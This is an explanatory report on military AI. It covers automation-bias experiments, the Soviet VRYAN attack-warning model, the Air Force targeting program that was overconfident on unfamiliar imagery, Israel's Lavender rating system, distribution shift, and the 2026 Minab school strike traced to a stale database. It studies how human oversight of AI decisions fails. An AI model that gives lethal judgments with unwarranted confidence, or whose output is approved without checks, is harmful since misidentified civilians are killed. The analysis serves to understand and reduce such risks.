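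People can miss an algorithm's mistakes even when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Chatbots may have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when they used a language model.

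The radiologists' early experience of good advice may be important. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. As military software improves, its errors should become rarer, but the people who approve its output should also become less likely to catch them.

Time is another constraint. An officer who approves 200 targets in a ten-hour shift has an average of three minutes for each, and any target that needs a phone call leaves less time for the others. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that militaries built their oversight around the speed of human decisions and will have to redesign it. Long stretches of correct output also make supervision harder. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*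 (2026), an opinion article, argues that attention fades when a job consists mostly of doing nothing, and that operators gradually lose the skill they need to supervise the machine. The Patriot batteries had a human override, but Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as writing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

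The approver may also be unable to see where the advice came from. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as advice becomes harder to check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a decision-support system shapes the choice before the human gets involved. An officer who gets a ranked list of ten targets can reject the top one, but she may never learn what the software left off the list or which intercepted call put that target on it.

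The operator may also become less independent of the machine. In three experiments, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In the example, the number of aircraft the operator would get right on her own falls from 6 to 5, then to 4, and she shares more of the machine's errors.

On this evidence, a human's approval is a useful safeguard when the person has time, has some evidence that did not come through the machine, and can see the sources. Without these conditions, approval mainly determines who is blamed. US law doesn't specifically require them. According to Lyngaas, it makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where the military can use AI in the process that leads to a strike. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics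 warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

### From a survey to a crisis

The aircraft task has a right answer, which is visible in the picture in the easier rounds. A commander in a crisis is more likely to need to judge what a rival government intends, and no picture can show that. Horowitz and Kahn chose the task partly because fairly junior personnel would do it in real life, which makes it suitable for a survey but a poor model of a head of government's decision.

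The participants also worked alone, and no lives depended on their choices. A real commander may have staff who object, impatient superiors and little sleep. These differences could make her more or less careful than a student answering a survey. Fear of killing the wrong people might make her more careful, while fear of being attacked first might make her less so. She may also not know that a machine is involved. The commanders in the ship episode did not, whereas every participant knew whether the adviser was an algorithm.

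Another limitation of the West Point experiment is that it could only detect people acting on wrong advice. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, which could matter just as much if a warning system misses a real attack.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study that came somewhat closer to the decisions a commander faces. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. They then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their judgement, and the share was almost the same for the robot (49%) as for the human (48%). When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their judgement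 again.

Some participants might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again, and the experiment had no group without advice to compare them with. Still, half is much more than the 14% at West Point. The most likely reason is that people have nothing to check the advice against in a moral dilemma, just as they don't when judging a rival's intentions. The robot and the human also had equal effects, which suggests that part of the problem is a deference to advisers in general that militaries had long before AI.

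### Training and interface changes

One idea is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such interventions, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced excessive trust in AI. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Asking for a first answer is not enough by itself. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments all gave one before they saw the advice, and many still deferred to it.

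Showing users the reasons for an AI's output is a less promising remedy for automation bias. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, it does not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes raises users' trust in wrong advice. This makes sense if the same system produces both the error and the explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more benefit in designs that get users to verify the output independently.

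Organisations can also change how people use a machine. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that training, doctrine and certification can create or reduce automation bias in a unit, though accidents remain possible. CSET's report on decision-support systems recommends examining operators involved in lethal operations and regularly certifying their units. The West Point result offers some support for training, but a proper test would randomly assign officers to receive it.

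Telling users how well a system has been tested takes little effort, and it influenced the cadets. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the label carried no information in the experiment, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the label. The cadets were still reasonable to believe it. If a contractor or a hurried test office overstated a real system's performance, the overstatement would most mislead officers who pay attention to such labels.

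## The Soviet computer model that looked for signs of a surprise attack

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, built a computer model to help judge whether the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model appears in the declassified American record as VRYAN, after the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Historians often drop the word for "surprise" and write RYaN.

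VRYAN is an early case of a government using a computer and a very large collection of data to judge a rival's intentions. It did not use machine learning. As far as the public record shows, specialists chose its factors and weights themselves. The United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so there were no past examples to fit a model to. Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders relied on VRYAN.

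Most of the public detail about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but only with American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

### A scale with the United States at 100

According to the Advisory Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret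 figures on the budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received results monthly.

The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at a fixed value of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet rating | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety, in the view of the model's experts |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
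| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the rating fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out passage, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of such a drop. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and it could not tell how much the results influenced the Politburo's thinking.

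The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model measured relative strength, from which the analysts inferred the danger of an attack, but it did not test that assumption. A shortage of foreign currency in Moscow or ordinary American growth could therefore make war look more likely, even if Washington did nothing. The model fixed the United States at 100, so if American power grew by a third, a Soviet Union that stood still would fall from 60 to 45. The analysts also had some reason to doubt their assumption, because the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

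The low ratings may still have been accurate. Soviet forces needed to deliver 6,100 warheads to meet their wartime goals. The board used American simulations that approximated the model, and estimated that Soviet forces could have delivered only about 25% of that number after a surprise American first strike. Soviet leaders had good reason to feel vulnerable, but this did not mean that the United States intended to exploit their weakness.

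The board suspected that a numerical model appealed to these leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They also had reason to fear surprise. The historian Simon Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the senior Soviet commanders of the 1980s had come of age during the Second World War and had seen the results of Germany's surprise attack in 1941.

### The search for signs abroad

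A measure of national strength can't show that an attack is about to begin. In the spring of 1981, KGB head Yuri Andropov told an agency conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. He made strategic military intelligence the KGB's top priority and ordered a special institute to have its first requirements ready for stations abroad by November. Some officers felt the short deadline led to poor requirements.

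Some items on the resulting list were sensible, such as the president's airborne headquarters and the activities of the National Security Council. Others were stranger. The Advisory Board reports that the KGB wanted to know about flows of gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. In 1984 the London station was told to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

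In February 1983 Moscow also told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. These reports could have been a safeguard, since a long run of them showing no change would have been evidence against an attack. But Moscow clearly wanted signs of war. None of the political officers in London who worked on the programme believed an attack was near, but the station sent alarming material to satisfy headquarters.

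In March 1984 the head of the London station ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an airbase in southern England, after the station found the story in a British newspaper. The story reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports customarily did not give specific sources, so the official format hid where the information came from, much as it did in the report on the Chinese ship in 2026. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters singled out that report as especially interesting.

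The board describes a cycle in which the leaders' fear led to more reports and the reports added to the fear. The list of signs the stations looked for was based on the premise that an attack might be coming. Their findings went into the database without the context that might have explained them, and headquarters took them as a reason to ask for more. The station sent the blood-donor report only because blood drives were on the list, yet the report looked like independent support for the premise. People can distort modern training data in a similar way by mostly collecting examples of what they expect to find.

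### A small index that raises a false alarm

A made-up index shows how such a list can produce an alarm in a peaceful week. Its five signs resemble ones Miles found in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, but the weights are invented. The index raises an alarm at 50 points.

| Sign | Weight | Cause in this week | Score before stations start looking | Score after they start looking |
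|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large troop movements | 30 | Annual exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Extra maintenance on missiles | 25 | Did not happen | 0 | 0 |
| Full car parks at government offices | 20 | Budget deadline | 0 | 20 |
| Major blood drive | 15 | Shortage at hospitals | 0 | 15 |
| Museums moving their treasures | 10 | Did not happen | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 30 | 65 |

Before the order goes out, headquarters knows only about the exercise, which the rival announced in advance. Once the stations start looking for the other signs, the same week scores 65 and sets off the alarm, even though the rival has done nothing different. If headquarters compares this with the score from before the order, it may also conclude that the danger has more than doubled.

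None of the signs in the index can lower the score. Suppose its designers had subtracted 20 points if the rival's defence minister was on holiday, and another 20 if its soldiers' families were still living near the border. If both were true, the week would have scored 25.

A sign should count for more if it appears much more often before an attack than in normal times. Hospitals run blood drives regularly, so one more is very weak evidence that an attack is coming. To weight the signs properly, the designers would have needed records from many weeks that preceded attacks, but the KGB had no American nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union to study.

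Acting on the alarm can also produce new evidence for it. If the frightened state puts its forces on alert, the rival may respond by doing extra maintenance on its missiles, which raises the score from 65 to 90. The maintenance is a real military preparation, but the rival would not have done it without the alert.

### Petrov's decision

The Soviet Union also had satellites that detected missile launches, which were a more direct source of warning. The Advisory Board reports that the satellites covered all the American land-based missile fields only from 1983, and that the improved system gave about 30 minutes' warning of launches from them. After confirming an attack, Soviet leaders would usually have had at most ten minutes to decide how to respond.

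On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched numerous missiles. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly suspected an error and treated the warning as false. Soviet forces were quick to see hostility at the time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people on board. According to Miles, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, said the Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" the plane was on a reconnaissance mission.

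Petrov's decision may have averted a panicked retaliation, as The Conversation says it did, though his superiors might have doubted the warning too. People often treat the decision as proof that a human can save the world by ignoring a machine, but if the missiles had been real, it would have used up most of the little time Soviet leaders had to respond.

Petrov also had an easier claim to check than the officers who worked on VRYAN, because real missiles would arrive within about half an hour. The claim that the United States was preparing an attack had no such deadline, and another quiet month could just mean that the preparations were continuing. The Advisory Board thinks the fear faded partly because the attack, which some Soviet leaders had expected for more than two years, never came. When a London officer tried to discuss the programme with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985,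 the colleague replied with "a strong Russian expletive".

### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Six weeks after Petrov's decision, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In the fictional scenario, wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen led to a Soviet invasion of West Germany and eventually to an all-out nuclear attack by NATO. The 1983 exercise tested new communications procedures, and its script moved NATO's forces through several stages of alert. The Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

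The Soviet reaction was unusual. Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an attack and flew more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Commanders suspended other flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness. The board calls his decision fortunate, but ill-informed because nobody had told him how afraid the Soviet leadership might be.

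The board had little doubt that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how much. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that fought for 12 years to get the report released, considers it proof that the war scare was real. The group had earlier argued that the Soviets were both posturing and afraid.

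American intelligence had concluded otherwise in two formal estimates in 1984, judging that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Moscow could fear an American nuclear strike because he knew the idea was preposterous. This fits Jervis's hypothesis that a government which means no harm tends to assume its rival knows this. Reagan was less sure, and the National Security Archive (2013) quotes him as concluding that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat".

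Miles rejects the idea that the exercise nearly caused a war, arguing that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983. Barely a month earlier, Kryuchkov had told the Stasi that the central decisions about the project "have yet to be taken". The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Many officials also distrusted computers for such work. One senior party official remarked that American warning computers often mistook geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief thought RYaN a waste of time.

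Miles also argues that the link between RYaN and Able Archer rests on one witness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and defected in 1985, described the alarm in several books, and many later writers repeated his account. The KGB documents he smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed but do not connect it to the exercise. Senior Soviet officials who wrote candidly about the period do not mention Able Archer. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war."

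This is a strong case against the more dramatic accounts, but it is weaker evidence that nobody in Moscow was afraid, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Miles acknowledges that records from its allies are an imperfect substitute. A few sick and isolated leaders may have had fears they never shared with East German officials.

Part of the disagreement may also come from the name. The board's 100-point scale measured national strength, while the unfinished project that Miles describes was meant to combine signs of an approaching attack. The KGB could have been using the scale while it was still arguing about the project. The board's sources for the scale remain secret, so historians cannot easily check this.

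The case is therefore weak evidence that a computer model nearly started a nuclear war. The timing doesn't support that claim either, since the board dates the rating of 45 to 1984 and the blood-donor report to around March of that year, months after Able Archer. It is better evidence that when an intelligence service asks its officers for signs of war, they will report some, even if they don't believe them. Much of the detail about London probably comes from Gordievsky too, but he was describing his own office, which he knew far better than the Politburo's fears.

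## Targeting systems trained on biased or incomplete data

Specialists chose VRYAN's weights by hand, but a machine-learning model learns its weights from examples, so faults in the examples can pass into the model. Two targeting systems, one American and one Israeli, show how this can produce wrong answers with high confidence. They are easier to study than a system that judges a government's intentions, because they dealt with missiles and individuals, and people could check some of the answers.

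### A missile seen from above

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on data it then received from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above.

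Simpson said that on the unfamiliar imagery the program was right 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The 25% is the measured result, and the 90% is the program's own confidence. The headline could be misread as saying that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%, but Simpson gave no figure for accuracy on the first kind of imagery. A 2026 Military Times article also treats 90% as the program's confidence, but it says the program scored 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes only a test. Both percentages are round numbers from a talk, and Simpson did not say how many images they covered or what counted as a correct answer.

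Although these figures are rough, the error is large. An officer who trusted the stated confidence would have put the odds that an answer was right at nine to one. The real odds were one to three, so he would have overestimated the odds by a factor of 27.

Such models often wrongly assign high confidence to unfamiliar pictures. The last step in a typical model converts its raw outputs into percentages that add up to 100 across the labels its developers supplied. If the only labels are "missile" and "no missile", those two percentages must add up to 100 even for a picture unlike anything in the training data. Training pushes the percentages for familiar pictures towards 0 or 100, and nothing in training makes them less extreme for other kinds of picture. A model that relies on long, thin shapes, for example, may give a drainpipe seen from above a 95 percent score for "missile".

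Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that this brittleness comes from training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Companies that make driverless cars can film more streets, but armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little of anything else, and they can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. In this test the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure. Image recognition has also improved since 2021, so the 25% figure doesn't show how well current programs work.

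### How Lavender rated people

Israel's military used a system called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The main account, +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), +972 published it with its sister outlet Local Call and shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation.

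The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers supplied information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program identified characteristics that these people shared and searched for them in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine without naming Lavender. In the book, characteristics that raise a person's rating include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

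Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a presentation in which a Unit 8200 officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the organisation believes was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. A launcher classifier is trained on examples of both launchers and other vehicles, but here the developers had only a list of suspected militants and a much larger group that nobody had sorted. The program estimated who in the second group resembled the first. Human Rights Watch objects that many of the data points about such a large population would be unconfirmed, so the method relies heavily on guesswork. The method works best when the labelled people are a fair sample of all militants, which is unlikely because an intelligence service mostly knows about the ones it was able to detect.

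One of +972's sources had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender. He said they applied the label "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A rescue worker may make many short calls at night and travel from one bombed building to the next. If the developers label him an operative, the program will give high ratings to other rescuers with the same pattern. The officers said Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people with the same name and nickname as a militant.

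### What a 10% error rate implied

According to +972, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged about 90% of the selections correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system flagged 37,000 people.

If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were mistakes, it wrongly flagged 3,700. That rate comes from a sample, and if the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would allow a true figure anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. These figures are not death counts, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and its strikes on homes also killed people who were not on it. The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or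 two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks in.

The real error rate may well have been higher than 10%. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that on days without enough targets his unit attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them, or 2,000, are misidentified. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 30%, or 5,100, are misidentified. The list now has 37,000 names and 7,100 errors, an error rate of 19%, but officers may still be quoting the 10% figure from the earlier check.

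That check also measured affiliation with Hamas, whereas +972 describes the other 10% as people outside the group's military wing. A ministry clerk is affiliated with Hamas but is not a fighter. If the checkers counted such a clerk as correctly identified, they used the same loose category as the people who labelled the training data, so their check could not reveal the problem with the labels.

According to the sources, the only check on a junior target before a strike was confirming that the person was a man, which took B. about 20 seconds. This check could not catch a civilian man wrongly marked as a militant. B. still defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about grieving soldiers, but +972 gives no error rate for the slower manual process that Lavender replaced, so its report doesn't show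 which made fewer mistakes. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, also lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's systems. Without such assessments, an army doesn't learn which of its labels were wrong.

Israel's military (the IDF) rejects most of this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024, updated October 2026) added that it regularly updates the database and verifies its data. It also said that an entry can't be the sole basis for a target, that an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, and that a commander decides whether to strike.

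The military's denial that it uses any predictive AI is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. According to +972, the officer who gave it described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold, though he did not name Lavender and insisted that people made the decisions. Only the unnamed sources support the claim that officers skipped the required checks, and a written procedure doesn't show what officers did under pressure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

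### Four faults in the data

The Air Force program's training data apparently lacked the views it met in the second part of the test. Facial recognition has a similar weakness. The Lieber Institute at West Point notes that false matches are more likely with poor light, movement and awkward angles, all common in Gaza. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training data contained none.

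Wrong labels can do harm even when the data cover every condition. If developers label rescue workers as militants, collecting ten times as many examples with the same error will only make the model reproduce it more reliably.

A third fault is relying on a proxy, as the Israeli army did when it tracked phones to locate people. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Human Rights Watch describes a separate Israeli tool that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone locations to estimate how much of each block's population had left. After Israel cut the power lines, many people could not charge their phones. A block full of families with dead batteries would look evacuated, and a commander might conclude that it was safe to attack.

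Distribution shift has a formal definition. Let *x* be what the software observes and *y* the correct answer. The training examples follow one joint probability distribution, P_train(*x*, *y*), and the cases that the software meets in use follow another, P_use(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that

P_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_use(*x*, *y*).

Because P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*), P_train and P_use can differ in P(*x*), when the software meets different inputs, such as pictures from a new angle, or in P(*y* | *x*), when the same input comes to mean something else. The usual test on held-back examples estimates a model's error under P_train, but that estimate may not hold under P_use.

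The meaning of an input such as changing phones can change. One of +972's sources said that in war Palestinians "change phones all the time". The example below uses invented numbers for a town of 10,000 people with 100 militants.

| | Peacetime | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Militants who often change phones | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Civilians who often change phones | 198 of 9,900 | 5,940 of 9,900 |
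| Chance that someone who often changes phones is a militant | 29% | 1.3% |

The militants behave as they did before, but the sign is now almost useless. A model fitted in peacetime would still add the same number of points for it. SIPRI calls this data drift and notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. Ordinary records also go out of date, as in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab.

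Distribution shift can occur because the training data lacks some conditions, or because conditions change after a complete dataset was collected. Wrong labels and poor proxies cause errors even without a shift. An earlier SIPRI paper by Blanchard and Bruun instead sorts bias by whether it enters a system from society, data processing or use. This helps identify who could have prevented a fault, though a fault may have more than one origin.

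### From missiles to intentions

All four faults become worse when a model has to judge a government's plans. Those plans are much harder to verify than whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, which an inspector can check in person. Some of the experts SIPRI consulted stressed that the more an assessment depends on human behaviour, the more vulnerable it is to bias. They were concerned with targets, such as a building that a system might mistake for a military site because of religious gatherings around it. The same reasoning applies when a model judges a government's plans from signs such as many officials working late in the capital.

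The first difficulty is that any two rivals have had at most a handful of run-ups to war, and often none. Suppose a model is trained on five, and the attacker called up its reservists in each. That pattern could be a coincidence. Even if attackers called up reservists only 55% of the time, all five would do so in about one in 20 such samples (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Developers can add wars between other countries, but those had different weapons, terrain and leaders. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable even for testing a system meant for another.

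People also choose which events to record. Historians write at length about the weeks before a war and much less about weeks that did not lead to one. Suppose developers collect 10 run-ups to war, all with large troop movements, and 10 quiet periods without any. A model fitted to these 20 cases will treat troop movements as an almost certain sign of attack. If the developers left out 190 exercises after which the troops went home, the real chance of an attack after a large movement is 10 in 200, or 5%. The model would therefore make a routine exercise look like preparation for war.

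Incomplete data can just as easily make a model miss a real attack. If a rival has held two large exercises a year for 20 years, the data contain 40 troop movements and no attacks. A model that classifies every movement as an exercise will be right about all 40. It will also classify troops gathering for an invasion as an exercise, and a rival that suspects this can schedule the invasion for a week when it usually holds one.

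Rivals hide what matters most, such as orders, war plans and arguments among their leaders. Satellites and intercepts mainly record what rivals can't hide or don't bother hiding. Developers may therefore have excellent data on the trucks at a border but none on what the president has decided. Some rivals may also corrupt the data deliberately.

It is also unclear who could label the data correctly. Suppose a government prepares an attack but calls it off when it sees that its neighbour has mobilised. The plan may stay secret for decades, so developers will label the episode "no attack". The model is then trained on an example in which real signs of an attack look like a false alarm. Developers could instead use the judgements of past intelligence analysts as labels, but these are only estimates of the rival's intentions. If the analysts were too suspicious, the model will reproduce their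 bias, and officials may mistake its agreement with the analysts for independent confirmation.

Armed forces can produce more data by recording their own exercises. But the officers who play the enemy usually act on their own side's beliefs about it, nobody expects to die, and safety rules limit what units can do. A model trained on these records could become good at predicting what a country's own officers think its rival would do, which may differ from what the rival would actually do.

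### Remedies and their limits

Recent work on bias offers several remedies, though nearly all of it concerns targeting. The SIPRI report, which drew on a February 2025 workshop with 15 experts, uses "bias" to mean an unintended and unfair tilt against groups of people, so the term would not cover a program that fails to spot missiles. Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in a shorter version, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, that such bias appears in subtler ways than policy debates suggest.

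SIPRI discusses collecting recent data from the place where the military intends to use the system. Smaller, more specific collections may also make it easier for users to notice bias. Recent local data addresses missing conditions and some drift, but collecting detailed data about local people usually means more surveillance of them. The developers may also not know where the system will be used. Private companies train many of the general models that military software now depends on, possibly long before anyone has a particular war in mind.

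SIPRI's experts also want users to know what the training data contained, how people labelled it and how the system performed in tests. A notice reading "oblique views of single missiles only" would have warned anyone using the Air Force program not to trust its 90% figure. Some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states share this view. Companies often keep the data secret, and some technical experts think nobody can audit machine-learning systems well enough anyway.

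Synthetic data is a more technical remedy for conditions missing from the training data. Defense One describes it as artificial pictures or video that developers generate from real data. From 200 photographs of a launcher, they might produce 100,000 images by varying the angle, light and weather. This could have given the Air Force program its missing overhead views. But the new images repeat the faults of the originals. If 10 of the 200 photographs are mislabeled, 5,000 of the 100,000 images will be too. Developers also cannot generate a faithful picture of a new launcher that nobody has photographed, so they still need real images from the field to test the result.

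Synthetic data for predicting a rival's intentions would come from many simulated crises. Somebody has to decide how the simulated rival behaves, and the model will then reflect that person's theory of the rival. Running a large number of simulations could make the theory look well supported without adding any evidence about the real government.

Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have put safeguards in place. It argues that armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, so the systems are being tested in combat. The moratorium it proposes would not cover software that only forecasts what a rival will do.

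Some militaries and companies restrict what they let the software do. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in 2026 said that it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes an Air Force official named Cropsey, whose office oversees roughly 50 programmes for a future "battle network". He said that if the Air Force keeps its uses of AI narrow, operators can still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, and can second-guess the system. This is reasonable when the system is identifying a missile in a photograph. But an official who reads that a rival is 40% likely to attack within the week has seen very few comparable situations, and her intuition may come from the same few wars as the model's training data.

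## The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. American records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The listing was about ten years out of date, and neither the people nor the software that handled it before the strike caught the mistake.

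The first missile hit at about 11:15 a.m. and a second followed within a minute, according to a teacher whose account appears in the casualty record of Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. The school had just asked parents to collect their children because the war had begun. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. In April Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, which replaced an earlier Iranian figure of 168. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations had given a figure of at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). The toll is uncertain partly because doctors could identify many of the bodies only by DNA.

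### How the record went out of date

The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that the school building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was marked out on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post (2026) found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. It isn't clear exactly when the school opened.

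In 2019, an American analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed the changes and remarked on them in a digital intelligence tool, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. The tool had no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

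These later reviews are harder to explain than the lost remark. A missing link between two systems explains how one remark was lost, but every later reviewer could have looked at a recent image. They may have looked at old images, or seen the changes and recorded them in another unlinked tool. Bloomberg's sources say that at least two systems for remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database.

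The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It dates from the 1980s, and staff often enter data into it by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs". The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is responsible for MIDB, is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule and both systems are now running. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, after the strike, MIDB is still the authoritative source.

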